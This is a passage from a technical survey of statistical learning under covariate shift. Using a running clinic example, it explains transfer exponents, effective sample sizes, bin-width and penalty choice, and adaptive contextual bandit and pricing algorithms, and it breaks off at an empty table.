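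The clinic usually doesn't know γ. Kpotufe and Martinet give a method for requesting labels that doesn't require it, based on an earlier procedure by Christopher Berlind and Ruth Urner. The method starts with the old records, which are all labeled, and a pool of unlabeled new inputs. For each new input, it finds the 2k nearest inputs in the combined data. If at least k of them are already in the labeled set, it skips the new input. Otherwise it adds the input to the set and requests its label. In the age example, it would probably skip a 50-year-old but might request the outcome of a 97-year-old. The method applies this check for a range of values of k at once.

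To classify an input, the method starts with a small k and increases it. For each k it computes an interval around the estimated probability, with width proportional to 1/√k. The intervals overlap as long as noise is the main source of error. When they stop overlapping, bias has become the main source, and the method stops. This is a version of Lepski's method, a standard way to choose how much to average when the smoothness of the relation is unknown. The resulting classifier matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring the values of γ, α, β or d.

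Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that, with high probability, the method requests no labels if n_Q is below a constant times n_P^(d/(d+γ)). For 10,000 old records with d = γ = 1, this threshold is on the order of 100 new inputs, but new labels become important only at about 1,585. Between these two numbers, the method may request labels that help little. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a tighter threshold is possible without knowing α and β.

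Suk and Kpotufe use the same exponent to bound a bandit's regret after a shift.

### Averaging over the new inputs

The transfer exponent depends on the worst-covered inputs, even if few new patients are there. Pathak and colleagues replace it with an average,

ρ_h = average over new inputs x of 1 / P(B(x, h)).

About n_P · P(B(x, h)) of the n_P old records lie within distance h of x, and the variance of their average outcome is inversely proportional to that number. The average variance over the new patients is therefore ρ_h / n_P, up to a constant. Adding the squared bias, which is of order h^(2β), gives a bound on the average squared error.

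How fast ρ_h grows as h shrinks determines the minimax rate. If γ is finite and there is one input variable, ρ_h grows at most like h^(−(γ+1)). Pathak and colleagues show that the hardest problems with a given γ reach this limit, so the transfer exponent gives the right rate for them, but many other problems are easier. In the age example with β = 1, γ = 1 implies that the squared error shrinks like n_P^(−1/2), while the average measure gives n_P^(−2/3), up to a logarithm, which is the same rate as with new data. By the transfer exponent, 10,000 old records are worth about 1,000 new ones, but by the average measure they are worth about 10,000, up to the logarithm. Old records are very sparse near age 100, but this has little effect on the average measure because only 1 percent of the new patients are over 99.2.

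The average measure is therefore more accurate for predicting an average outcome across patients. The exponent is still a useful guide to the worst case, for example if the clinic mainly cares about its oldest patients.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) measures the shift by the density ratio and studies kernel methods, which build a flexible curve from similarities between inputs. If the ratio is bounded, kernel ridge regression, which penalizes complicated curves, is near-optimal without weights when the penalty is chosen well, and choosing it requires only an upper bound on the ratio. Fitting the old data as closely as possible under a preset limit on the curve's complexity does strictly worse. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average under P, the fit needs weights, with a cap on the largest ones.

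The transfer exponent γ is far too pessimistic when a normally distributed input moves by one standard deviation. The density ratio then has no upper limit and γ is infinite, because P becomes thinner and thinner relative to Q far out in the tail. But the squared ratio still has a finite average, and by the formula for weighted averages 1,000 old records are worth about 370 new ones. The exponent is better for the example of the line in the square, where no density ratio exists.

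### Inputs with no upper limit

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) proposes an index for inputs that have no upper limit, such as the length of a hospital stay. The index is the largest s for which the average of p(x)^(−s) over the new inputs stays finite, where p is the density of the old data. A larger index means easier transfer, the opposite of γ. The new data have their own index, which measures how well they cover their own tail.

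Suppose lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution, in which long stays become steadily rarer, and the average stay doubles. The index is then 1/2 for the old data and 1 for the new. If β = 1, the squared error shrinks like n_P^(−1/2) with old data alone and like n_Q^(−2/3) with new data alone. With 10,000 old records or 1,000 new ones, both come to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. With both datasets together the rate is

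(n_P · n_Q)^(−1/3),

which is about 0.0046. If the old data simply counted as another 1,000 new records, the error would be 0.0063, and the gap widens as both samples grow.

The gain comes from having many old records of short stays and relatively more new records of long ones, and from letting the learner choose how many neighbors to average for each input. The gain occurs only for certain combinations of indexes and sample sizes. In the example, n_Q has to be between 100 and 10,000. Zamolodtchikov's theory also excludes normal distributions and densities that fall gradually to zero at some point, as in the age example.

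Smoothness doesn't always make up for thin coverage. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) studies how to estimate an average outcome under Q from old data. The error shrinks as fast as for a simple average when coverage is good, but more slowly when it is poor. The paper's lower bound shows that poor coverage slows the rate however many bounded derivatives the relation between covariates and outcome has.

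### Inputs close to a line or surface

Smoothness does help when the new inputs lie on a lower-dimensional part of the old ones. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, use the example of one person's handwritten digits within a large image collection. They find an effective sample size of

n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d_P)) + n_Q,

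which agrees with Kpotufe and Martinet's formula for a nearly uniform Q when γ = d_P − d, but also allows β above 1. With d_P = 10 and d = 2, a million old images are worth 100 new ones if β = 1 and about 4,000 if β = 5. A smoother relation lets the learner average over a wider region, which contains more of the old images.

Real inputs rarely lie exactly on a line or surface. Wang and colleagues allow them to be up to a distance δ away and find that the rate is the same as for an exact line or surface if δ is well below the width of the best region to average over, because the averaging blurs the deviation. For a line in a square with β = 1 and 10,000 old records, worth 1,000 new ones, this threshold is about 1,000^(−1/3) = 0.1. If δ is well above 0.1, each new record is worth about 1/δ old ones, or two at δ = 0.5. For deviations below the threshold, Wang and colleagues also give a method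 that estimates d and β from the data and comes close to the best rate.

### Neural networks and dependent records

The results so far assume that records are independent. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, drop this assumption for deep neural networks. They replace the sample size n with an effective number of observations, which is at most n and is smaller when the records depend strongly on one another. For example, a year of daily patient counts contains less information than 365 independent counts if each day resembles the one before.

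Penalizing the number of active connections in the networks removes the need to know the smoothness in advance. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted network is near-optimal for several common kinds of dependence. If the ratio is unbounded but all its moments are finite, a network with capped weights is near-optimal. When the ratio is unknown, one network estimates it and a second uses the estimates as weights.

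This theory covers dependent data but not continuing drift, because it requires the training data to come from a process whose distribution is stable over time. It also measures the shift by the density ratio, so it doesn't cover cases like the line in the square.

### When the relation is not quite the same

Old data can still have some value even if the relation between inputs and outcomes differs in the new data. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, give the example of breast cancer screening. The large old dataset marks a woman as at risk only if she had a test and the test found a risk. The small new dataset comes from testing randomly chosen women. If half of the women at risk get tested, regardless of their other characteristics, every probability in the old data is half its true value, so a true probability of 50 percent appears as 25 percent.

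The old data then still rank the women correctly, and the learner needs the new data only to find the right cutoff, 25 percent instead of 50. The method of Reeve and colleagues estimates the probabilities from old records near each input, then uses new records to split the population into groups and choose a cutoff for each. It is near-optimal for this kind of problem, but its guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than Kpotufe and Martinet's because it must also work when the old and new relations differ.

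## How the old distribution leads to the wrong bin width

The exchange rates between old and new data assume that the learner averages over a region of the right size. If the learner chooses that size using the old patients, the size may be wrong for the new ones. Suk and Kpotufe describe this problem for contextual bandits, where a fixed rule often sets the bin width.

### A schedule that runs on the clock

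Many bandit methods make their bins narrower as patients accumulate. After t patients spread evenly over d characteristics, noise and bias balance when 1/√(t · r^d) = r, which gives the schedule

r = t^(−1/(2+d)).

The bin-width schedule gives the best provable regret if the patients fill the space nearly evenly and their distribution never changes. It depends only on the number of patients so far, t, and the dimension d. Halving the bin width takes 8 times as many patients if d = 1 and 32 times as many if d = 3.

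Suppose the clinic's old patients vary independently in age, blood pressure and weight, so they fill three dimensions. The new patients differ only in age, so they lie on a line. The transfer exponent γ is then 3 − 1 = 2. Let the change come after n_P = 100,000 patients, let the margin exponent α be 0, and ignore constants and logarithms. The clinic doesn't notice the change and keeps using the bin width for three dimensions, r = t^(−1/5).

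| New patients so far | Width on the old schedule | Best width | Noise plus bias, old schedule | Noise plus bias, best width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Right after the shift, the old width is still best because the clinic has only old patients to average. A bin of width 0.1 on the line contains about 100,000 · 0.1³ = 100 of them, which makes noise and bias equal. They balance at the old width because γ = d_P − d, so 2 + d + γ = 2 + d_P.

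The old schedule's bins become too wide later, as new patients accumulate on the line. After about 1,000 new patients, a bin of width 0.1 contains more new patients than old ones, and the best width starts to fall as (t − n_P)^(−1/3). After 100,000 new patients, the best width is about 0.02, but the old schedule still gives about 0.09, roughly four times too wide.

### What a wrong width costs

Bins that are too wide average together patients who need different treatments. If the clinic's patients are between 20 and 100 years old, a width of 0.087 is 7 years and a width of 0.022 is less than 2. Suppose treatment A works better up to age 70 and B works better after that. In a bin from 68 to 75, B has the higher average, so the clinic gives B to the 68-year-olds even though A works better for them. More patients make the averages more precise, but B's is still higher.

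With α = 0, the regret per patient can be on the order of the bin width. Over the first 100,000 new patients, the widths sum to about 9,300 on the old schedule and 3,200 with the best width, again ignoring constants.

Right after a shift, bins can be too narrow and so contain too few patients. In the earlier example, the new patients' ages are evenly spread, but the density of old patients fell linearly to zero at age 100. Age is the only covariate, so after 100,000 old patients the schedule gives r = 0.022, and the top bin holds about 46 of them. With 23 patients on each treatment and true cure rates of 60 and 50 percent, the worse treatment looks better about one time in four. Since γ is 1 here, the best width right after the shift is 100,000^(−1/4) = 0.056. The top bin would then hold about 316 patients, and the chance of picking the wrong treatment would be about 4 percent.

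A shift from few dimensions to many has a similar but longer-lasting effect. If the old patients lie on the line and the new ones fill the cube, the old schedule gives a width of 0.017 after 100,000 new patients. The average bin then contains half a new patient, and the old records don't help because almost none of the new patients are near the line. The best width would be 0.1, with 100 new patients per bin.

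### The width an oracle would choose

The examples so far have the new patients spread evenly, but in general they can bunch up in any way, and then the margin exponent matters too. A bin needs about 1/r² patients to bring its noise down to the level of its bias. After m new patients, any bin whose share of the new distribution is below 1/(m · r²) will typically fall short. There are about r^(−d) bins, so these thin bins can together hold up to r^(−d) / (m · r²) of the new patients. Bias, in contrast, causes wrong choices only for patients whose two best treatments are within about r of each other. By the definition of α, these are at most a share of order r^α. Narrower bins mean fewer near-ties but more thin bins, and the two shares are equal when

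r = m^(−1/(2+α+d)).

For old patients the calculation is the same, except that P may give a bin as little as r^γ times the share that Q gives it, which adds γ to the exponent. An oracle uses whichever group of patients allows the narrower bins. Up to constants and logarithms, the oracle width in round t is therefore

r = min{ n_P^(−1/(2+α+d+γ)), (t − n_P)^(−1/(2+α+d)) }.

Suk and Kpotufe give this formula and show that it leads to near-optimal regret. With K treatments, they divide the patient counts by a factor of order K log K because each patient provides information about only one treatment.

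The formula requires n_P, γ, α and d, and correcting only some of them can do harm. If the clinic switched to the correct dimension but kept counting from its first patient, its bins would shrink to 0.022 at the shift, and each would contain about one old patient. If it also restarted the count at the shift, the first bin would cover the whole age range. After 100 new patients the width would still be 0.22, although the old records already support a width of 0.1.

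The best width also depends on the margin exponent α. After 100,000 new patients in the example, the best width is 0.022 if α = 0 and the patients are spread evenly, but 0.056 if α = 1 and they may bunch up. Since γ, α and d all depend on where the new patients fall, the clinic cannot learn them from old records alone, however many it has. Suk and Kpotufe's method sets the width from patient counts, without using any of the four numbers.

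### The number of neighbors

A nearest-neighbor method has this problem too. Its region shrinks automatically where patients are dense, but the best number of neighbors, k, still depends on the distribution. In the formula of Kpotufe and Martinet, the best k is of order N^(2/d₀), where N is the effective sample size and d₀ is 2 + d in the clinic's case.

In the three-dimensional example, the right k for the old patients alone is 100,000^(2/5) = 100. This is still right immediately after the shift, when N is 1,000 and d₀ is 3. After 100,000 new patients, the best k is about 2,200, but a rule designed for three dimensions gives 200,000^(2/5), or about 130. Those 130 neighbors are very close in age, so there is hardly any bias, but the noise is 1/√130, or about 0.09. Bins that follow the old schedule have a bias of about 0.09 and little noise. In both cases, the clinic gets roughly the accuracy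 that would be best in three dimensions, even though its problem is now one-dimensional.

The best k can also change when the dimension stays the same. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov and Hang, 2024) gives a formula for inputs with no upper limit. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed hospital stays, the best k for 10,000 old records is about 100 if the distribution doesn't change. If the average stay doubles, the formula gives about 22, because more of the new patients are in the region where old records are scarce and the 100th neighbor is far away. These figures and the ones that follow ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

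A single k for all patients is a compromise, and the new distribution determines which compromise is best. If k can vary from patient to patient, the conflict disappears. Zamolodtchikov derives the best k at input x from old data by balancing bias and noise there:

k(x) = (n_P · p(x))^(2β/(2β+d)),

where p(x) is the density of old records at x. If the average old stay was one week and β = 1, this gives about 240 neighbors for a one-week stay and 17 for a five-week stay. The formula doesn't contain Q, so with old data only, the best k for a given patient is the same whatever the mix of new patients. Letting k vary in this way improves the guaranteed squared error after the average stay doubles from about 0.05 to 0.01.

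### The penalty in kernel regression

In kernel ridge regression, the weight λ of the penalty on complicated curves plays the role of the bin width, because a larger λ gives a smoother curve. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, shows in a simulation how the best λ can change. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. Under P, five sixths of them are in the lower half of this range, and under Q, five sixths are in the upper half. Wang fitted curves to 250 old records with three penalties and measured the excess error under each distribution:

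| Penalty λ | Excess error under P | Excess error under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

The middle penalty is best for the old inputs, and the smallest is best for the new ones. A clinic that kept the middle penalty would have an error about 40 percent higher than necessary under Q.

Thin data need wider bins but a smaller penalty, because the penalty already smooths more where there are fewer records to offset it. For the kernel in this simulation, the distance over which the curve averages grows like √(λ/p(x)). The upper half has a fifth as many old records as the lower half, so the curve there averages over a distance √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long. Balancing noise and bias requires a distance only 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.7 times as long, so the penalty smooths the upper half too much.

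*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* gives a general formula. For kernels like Wang's and a density ratio of at most b, the best penalty for the unweighted fit is proportional to

b^(−1/3) · (log n_P / n_P)^(2/3).

A ratio bound of b = 8 therefore halves the penalty. If we ignore constants and logarithms in the paper's error bound, keeping the penalty for b = 1 would raise the error by about a third when b is 8 and make it five times as large when b is 1,000.

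With importance weighting, the best penalty changes in the opposite direction, because the weighted fit behaves as if it had fewer records and so needs more smoothing. This penalty is proportional to the effective sample size to the power −2/3, so a shift that cuts that size to an eighth quadruples the penalty. For kernels equivalent to a model with a fixed number of parameters, the recommended penalty for the unweighted fit doesn't depend on b.

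### The penalty in ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear formula and penalizes large coefficients, which shrinks them toward zero. Suppose the clinic predicts a blood test from age and weight, both scaled to variance 1 and uncorrelated in the old data. The true coefficients are 1 for age and 0.2 for weight, the noise variance is 1, and there are 100 records. For a coefficient β (here not the smoothness) and n records with noise variance σ², the penalty that minimizes the expected squared error is σ²/(n · β²). The best penalty is therefore 0.01 for age and 0.25 for weight.

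The same penalty applies to both coefficients, and the error in each one matters in proportion to how much that characteristic varies among the new patients. If the old patients differ mostly in weight and the new ones mostly in age, the best penalty is lower for the new patients than for the old ones. A penalty of 0.25 would make the age coefficient's expected squared error almost five times as large, 0.046 instead of 0.010, while a penalty of 0.01 would increase the weight coefficient's expected squared error by only about 23 percent.

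If all coefficients have the same size, the same penalty is best for all of them, so the mix of patients doesn't matter. Patil, Du and Tibshirani prove a version of this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) for random coefficients that are uncorrelated and typically equally large. The best penalty is then the number of inputs per record divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the covariate shift. With 200 inputs, 1,000 records and a ratio of 2, it is 0.1 for both old and new patients. Patil et al. consider such coefficients unrealistic, and for other patterns the best penalty generally depends on the new distribution.

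The best ridge penalty under Q can even be negative. With more inputs than records, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and ridge regression with a penalty of zero picks the smallest set, so the estimates are already shrunk. If the new inputs vary mostly in directions where the true coefficients are large, this shrinkage does more damage under Q than under P. A negative penalty undoes part of the shrinkage but adds noise. Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty can be negative under covariate shift even when the old inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, although without a shift it is never negative in that case. With fewer inputs than records, covariate shift alone cannot make the best penalty negative.

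Concept drift can make the best penalty negative even when there are fewer inputs than records. In one example, every true coefficient is twice as large in the new data. The old records then give coefficients that are too small, and a negative penalty enlarges them.

They also trained ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits and created a label shift by removing some digits from the test images. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

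## A learner that adapts to an unknown shift

Suk and Kpotufe's contextual bandit chooses a bin width for each patient by counting how many earlier patients were similar. It doesn't try to detect the shift. It needs the list of K treatments, an upper bound λ ≥ 1 on how fast expected outcomes change with the inputs (the Lipschitz constant), and a small probability δ that sets how cautious it is.

### What it does for each patient

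The algorithm uses a tree of nested bins. If age is the only input and patients are between 20 and 100, the widest bin covers all 80 years. The next level has two bins of 40 years, the one after that has four of 20, and so on. As fractions of the full range, the widths are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each patient belongs to one bin at every level, and each bin has its own list of candidate treatments, which starts with all K.

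The first 8K log(K/δ) patients get a treatment at random. After that, the algorithm does the following for each new patient:

1. Count the earlier patients in every bin that contains the new patient. Write n_r for the count in the bin of width r.
2. Choose the smallest width r that is at least √(8K log(K/δ) / n_r).
3. Take off this bin's list any treatment that a wider bin around it has already lost.
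4. For each remaining treatment, average the outcomes of all earlier patients in the bin who received it.
5. Remove every treatment whose average is more than 8λr below the highest average.
6. Pick one of the remaining treatments at random, with equal probabilities.

The expression under the root is a cautious version of 1/n_r, so the rule picks the narrowest bin whose width exceeds the noise. The following example leaves out the factor 8K log(K/δ) for now. The clinic has 10,000 patients from before the change, whose density fell linearly with age to zero at 100. The first patient after the change is 97.

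| Bin, ages | Width r | Old patients in bin | Noise, 1/√n_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.02 |
| 80 to 100 | 0.25 | 625 | 0.04 |
| 90 to 100 | 0.125 | 156 | 0.08 |
| 95 to 100 | 0.0625 | 39 | 0.16 |

The algorithm uses the 10-year bin because the 5-year bin has too few patients. For a 28-year-old arriving on the same day, it uses a 5-year bin, from 25 to 30, which holds about 1,130 patients from the old data. A schedule based on the total number of patients would give both patients the same bin width.

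The bin widths then change at different times. If the new patients' ages are evenly spread, the bin from 95 to 100 reaches the 256 patients it needs after about 3,500 new arrivals, and the algorithm starts to use it. The 28-year-old's bin narrows to 2.5 years only after about 15,000 arrivals, because earlier patients already supplied most of the information at that age.

The threshold for removing a treatment has a margin of safety. With high probability, each average is within 4λr of the true expected outcome of every patient in the bin, so if two averages differ by more than 8λr, the treatment with the lower average is worse for everyone in the bin. If A is better up to age 72 and B is better after that, a bin from 60 to 80 keeps both treatments, however many patients it contains. The only harm from a bin that is too wide is that some patients get a random treatment for longer. Close to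 age 72 the algorithm keeps randomizing for a long time, but the two treatments are almost equally good there.

Random choice also helps after a shift, because it keeps producing results on every treatment that might still be best, including for kinds of patients who are rare under P. If the clinic had always given its few 97-year-olds the treatment that was ahead, it would know almost nothing about the alternative by the time the nursing home opened. Suk and Kpotufe say that giving the candidates in rotation should work as well.

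Removal is permanent, which is safe only if expected outcomes don't change. If a dropped treatment later becomes the best one, the algorithm cannot detect the change.

### Why a count is enough

The algorithm counts the earlier patients in a bin, while an oracle calculates that number from the change point, γ and d. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which patients came before the change, because under covariate shift an old patient in the bin is as informative as a new one.

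Suk and Kpotufe prove that the chosen width is at most twice the noise plus bias of any other width r. There are two cases:

- If the chosen width is no larger than r, it is no larger than the bias at r, which is λr.
- If the chosen width is larger than r, then half the chosen width failed the test, so its noise was greater than that half. The bin of width r lies inside that failed bin, or is the same bin, so it has no more patients and at least as much noise.

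This holds for every r, and so also for the oracle's width, which nobody has to calculate.

The margin exponent α matters only when the algorithm removes treatments. Any remaining treatment is at most 16λr worse than the best one, with 8λr coming from the threshold and 8λr from errors in the two averages. So if the best treatment leads by more than 16λr, the algorithm has removed all the others and the regret is zero. Otherwise the regret is at most 16λr. By the same argument as for classification, the expected regret per patient is then of order r^(1+α). A larger α therefore lowers the regret, even though the algorithm has no estimate of α.

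Most of the proof deals with two complications. One is that the algorithm counts patients, but the averages depend on how many patients received each treatment. If a narrower bin had dropped a treatment earlier, the wider bin could have many patients but few results on that treatment. Suk and Kpotufe show that the algorithm always uses a bin before any narrower bin inside it. From this they derive that when a bin first comes into use, each candidate treatment has, with high probability, at least n_r/(4K) results there. With two treatments, that is an eighth of the patients in the bin.

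Patients can also bunch up, leaving some bins nearly empty. The noise in a bin depends on 1/Q(bin), where Q(bin) is the bin's share of the new patients. Averaged over the new patients, 1/Q(bin) equals the number of bins that contain any, since each such bin contributes Q(bin) · 1/Q(bin) = 1. That number is at most of order r^(−d). For old data, the matching average of 1/P(bin) is at most of order r^(−(d+γ)). Pathak and colleagues use essentially this average to measure a shift. It lets Suk and Kpotufe drop the assumption, used in earlier work on these bandits, that the inputs are nearly uniform.

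### The regret bound

Let n_Q be the number of rounds after the change and n the total number of rounds. If δ is of order 1/n², the expected regret after the change is at most a constant times

n_Q · [ min{ (K log(Kn)/n_P)^((α+1)/(2+α+d+γ)), (K log(Kn)/n_Q)^((α+1)/(2+α+d)) } + K log(Kn)/n_Q ].

Besides the Lipschitz condition and fixed expected outcomes, the theorem assumes that rounds are independent and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about how often treatments are nearly tied under P. Apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on K, the regret per round matches Kpotufe and Martinet's rate for classification, with β = 1 and a Q of any shape. A bandit that sees the result of only one treatment per patient therefore learns at the same rate as a classifier that sees every label.

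For α = d = 1 and 10,000 old patients, the average regret per round after the change is, up to constants:

| Old data | After 100 new rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| γ = 4 | 0.07 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| γ = 1 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| γ = 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Old data with γ = 1 cuts regret over the first 100 rounds by 75 percent, and old data with γ = 4 cuts it by about 30 percent. After 10,000 new rounds, the old data makes little difference in either case. If γ is infinite, the regret rate is the same as without old data, and the old data can improve only the constant factor.

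The bound applies to the rounds after the change alone, which is stronger than a bound on the total. In the example with α = 1 and one-dimensional old inputs, the guaranteed regret over the 10,000 old rounds is already of order 100. A learner could give all of the next 100 patients the worst treatment and add at most 100 to the total, so a bound of that order on total regret would not show whether the learner had adapted to the shift.

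### More than one change

The clinic's patients may have changed several times before reaching their current mix. Here Suk and Kpotufe replace γ with an average of the earlier periods' exponents, weighted by the number of patients in each period. The number of changes doesn't appear in the bound. In most earlier work on bandits in changing environments, regret grows with the number of changes or the total distance the distribution moves. That work also allows rewards to change, so old data can be wrong.

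The weighted average can greatly understate the value of old data. Suppose 5,000 old patients came from a population with γ = 0 and another 5,000 from one with γ = 4. The average is 2, so for α = d = 1, all 10,000 are worth 10,000^(4/6), or about 464, new patients under the bound. But the first 5,000 alone are worth about 5,000. If even one day's patients came from a population that didn't overlap with the new one, the average would be infinite and the entire history would be worth nothing under the bound. The algorithm does better than the bound because it counts useful patients regardless of what else is in the records. The bound is loose because a step in its proof replaces an average of powers of r with a single power.

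### Whether any method could do better

To show that their rate is close to the best possible, Suk and Kpotufe turn a two-armed bandit algorithm into a classifier. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 if the label is 1, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 if the label is 2. The algorithm's regret then equals, on average, the number of extra mistakes it makes as a classifier. Any algorithm with very low regret would therefore yield a classifier more accurate than Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound allows.

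The conversion adds an error of order 1/√n_Q, apart from logarithms, so the argument works only where the classification bound is larger than that. This requires α < d and n_P at most about n_Q^((2+α+d+γ)/(2+2α)). For example, with α = 0, d = γ = 1 and 1,000 new patients, the argument covers up to about a million old ones. The example in the table has α = d = 1, so it falls just outside the range. Where the argument applies, the upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors.

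### The simulations

Suk and Kpotufe tested the algorithm on a problem with three arms and inputs in a square. The new inputs were uniform, and the density of the old ones was proportional to the distance from one corner raised to the power γ, so old data were scarce near that corner. They built each arm's expected reward from 25 circular bumps that did not overlap, each pointing up or down at random, and raised or lowered the reward outside the bumps by a different random amount for each arm. One arm was therefore best everywhere outside the bumps, but others could be best inside them.

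Averaged over 20 runs, regret after the change fell as n_P increased and rose as γ increased, as the theorem predicts. Suk and Kpotufe tested two ways of placing the bumps. For one of them, they also ran an algorithm that Aleksandrs Slivkins published in 2014, which is more cautious because it allows an opponent to choose the inputs. Neither algorithm benefited from a small amount of old data, but with enough of it, Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm benefited more.

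The tests don't measure how much worse a learner does when it doesn't know the shift, because no learner in them is given the change point or γ. They also don't include a learner with a fixed schedule of bin widths. The old and new inputs each fill the whole square in every test, so no test resembles the clinic, where the old patients vary in three dimensions and the new ones in one. The data are artificial and satisfy the theorem's assumptions on the shift exactly.

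The constants are also too large for practical use. Take two treatments, λ = 1, 100,000 patients and δ = 1/n². Then 8K log(K/δ) is about 380. In a bin of width 1/8, the algorithm cannot remove a treatment, because the treatment's average would have to be more than 1 below the best and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. In a bin of width 1/16, it can remove a treatment whose average is more than 0.5 below the best, but it doesn't use such a bin until the bin contains about 97,000 patients. With ages spread evenly, the clinic would need about two million patients before it could drop any treatment, and until then it would choose at random for everyone. The proof relies on these constants, but a clinic would have to use much smaller ones, and the theorem doesn't establish how small they can safely be.

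### Records of someone else's decisions

Suk and Kpotufe's learner is already running under P, so it makes sure that the old data contain results on every treatment that might be best. A clinic that takes over another hospital's records can't choose which treatments those records cover. Cai, Cai and Li (2022) studied this case in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, where the old data are a fixed set of inputs, chosen arms and rewards, and the learner knows which data are old.

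They measure how well the old decisions covered the arms with an exploration coefficient,

κ = K · (the lowest probability, over all arms and all inputs possible under Q, with which the old policy chose that arm for that input).

If the hospital assigned treatments at random with equal probabilities, κ is 1. If there is any kind of patient who never got one of the treatments, κ is 0. Cai and colleagues prove that the minimax regret is of order

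n_Q · (n_Q + (κ · n_P)^((d+2β)/(d+2β+γ)))^(−β(1+α)/(d+2β)).

The bounds hold for a fixed number of arms, a smoothness β of at most 1, αβ ≤ d and nearly uniform new inputs. Because the new inputs are nearly uniform, α doesn't appear in the denominators, and the rates are faster than in Suk and Kpotufe's general case. The upper and lower bounds match without a logarithmic gap.

The coefficient simply shrinks the old dataset. If 5 percent of 10,000 old patients got treatment B, regardless of their characteristics, there are 500 results for B. A balanced trial with 1,000 patients would also have 500, and κ · n_P is 0.1 · 10,000 = 1,000. With α = β = γ = d = 1, this gives:

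| Share of old patients who got B | κ | Worth in new patients | Regret per round after 100 new rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 178 | 0.024 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 32 | 0.039 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |

Even unlimited old data cannot improve the rate when κ is 0. Cai and colleagues give an example with three arms in which the old policy always chose the third. The learner may then know the third arm's expected rewards exactly, but it still has to find out which of the other two is better, and this is as hard as a two-armed bandit problem with no old data.

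Like γ, κ describes the worst case. If the hospital randomized everyone except a small group of patients with kidney disease, who never got B, κ is 0, though the records are still very useful for everybody else. κ also doesn't depend on why a treatment is rare. If doctors stopped giving B to some patients because early results were clearly worse, κ would be lower, but a learner loses little by having few results on a treatment it has no reason to use.

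The algorithm of Cai and colleagues starts with one bin for all inputs and splits it as data accumulate. In each bin, it calculates how many results per treatment are needed to reduce the noise to the level of the bias, then subtracts those in the old records. Suppose a bin needs about 100 results per treatment and the records have 90 for A and 20 for B. The clinic then gives A to about 10 more patients and B to about 80, unless one treatment falls clearly behind first. If neither does, the algorithm splits the bin and carries both treatments over to the smaller bins. If the records already contain enough results for both, it splits the bin without experimenting on any new patients.

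This version needs β, γ and κ. A second version estimates the smoothness and does not need the exact values of γ and κ. It requires an extra condition on the reward functions, because in general no method can adapt to unknown smoothness. Its regret is higher by a logarithmic factor, and its guarantee also assumes that κ is not close to 0.

In simulations with two-dimensional inputs, averaged over 200 runs, the first version always had lower regret than a standard method that ignores old data. Cai and colleagues then varied how often the old policy chose the first of two arms. Regret was lowest when it chose each arm half of the time and rose about equally as the split shifted toward either arm. The adaptive version came reasonably close to the one that knew the parameters. These tests show that old data help, but they don't compare this way of using old data with simpler ones, such as pooling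 everything, because the only competitor used no old data.

### Setting prices

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing*, extended this work to sellers. A seller sees a customer's characteristics, sets a price and finds out how much revenue the sale brings. The arms are now all prices in a range, so κ becomes the lowest density with which the old seller used any price, compared with choosing prices uniformly. The minimax regret, up to logarithms, is

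n_Q · (n_Q + (κ · n_P)^((d+3)/(d+3+γ)))^(−1/(d+3)).

This is the rate of Cai and colleagues with β = 1 and α = 0. The dimension is d + 1 instead of d because the seller has to learn how revenue varies with the price as well as with the customer. With five customer characteristics the exponent is −1/8, so halving the regret per customer takes 256 times as much data.

The algorithm covers the combinations of customers and prices with balls. For each customer, it picks the ball with the highest optimistic estimate of revenue, which is the average so far plus allowances for noise and for the size of the ball, and draws a price from it. Once a ball has enough sales, the algorithm adds a smaller ball inside it. Old data can replace collecting these sales if there are enough of them. If there are slightly too few, the algorithm still needs the full number of new sales before it refines the ball.

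Wang and colleagues tested the method on 208,085 car loan applications that a large American online lender received between 2002 and 2004. They used five characteristics, including the loan amount, a competitor's interest rate and the customer's credit score. They treated East South Central, the region with the fewest applications (8,062), as the new market and used one of four other regions at a time as the old data.

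| Old data from | Applications | Regret with a quarter of them | Regret with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
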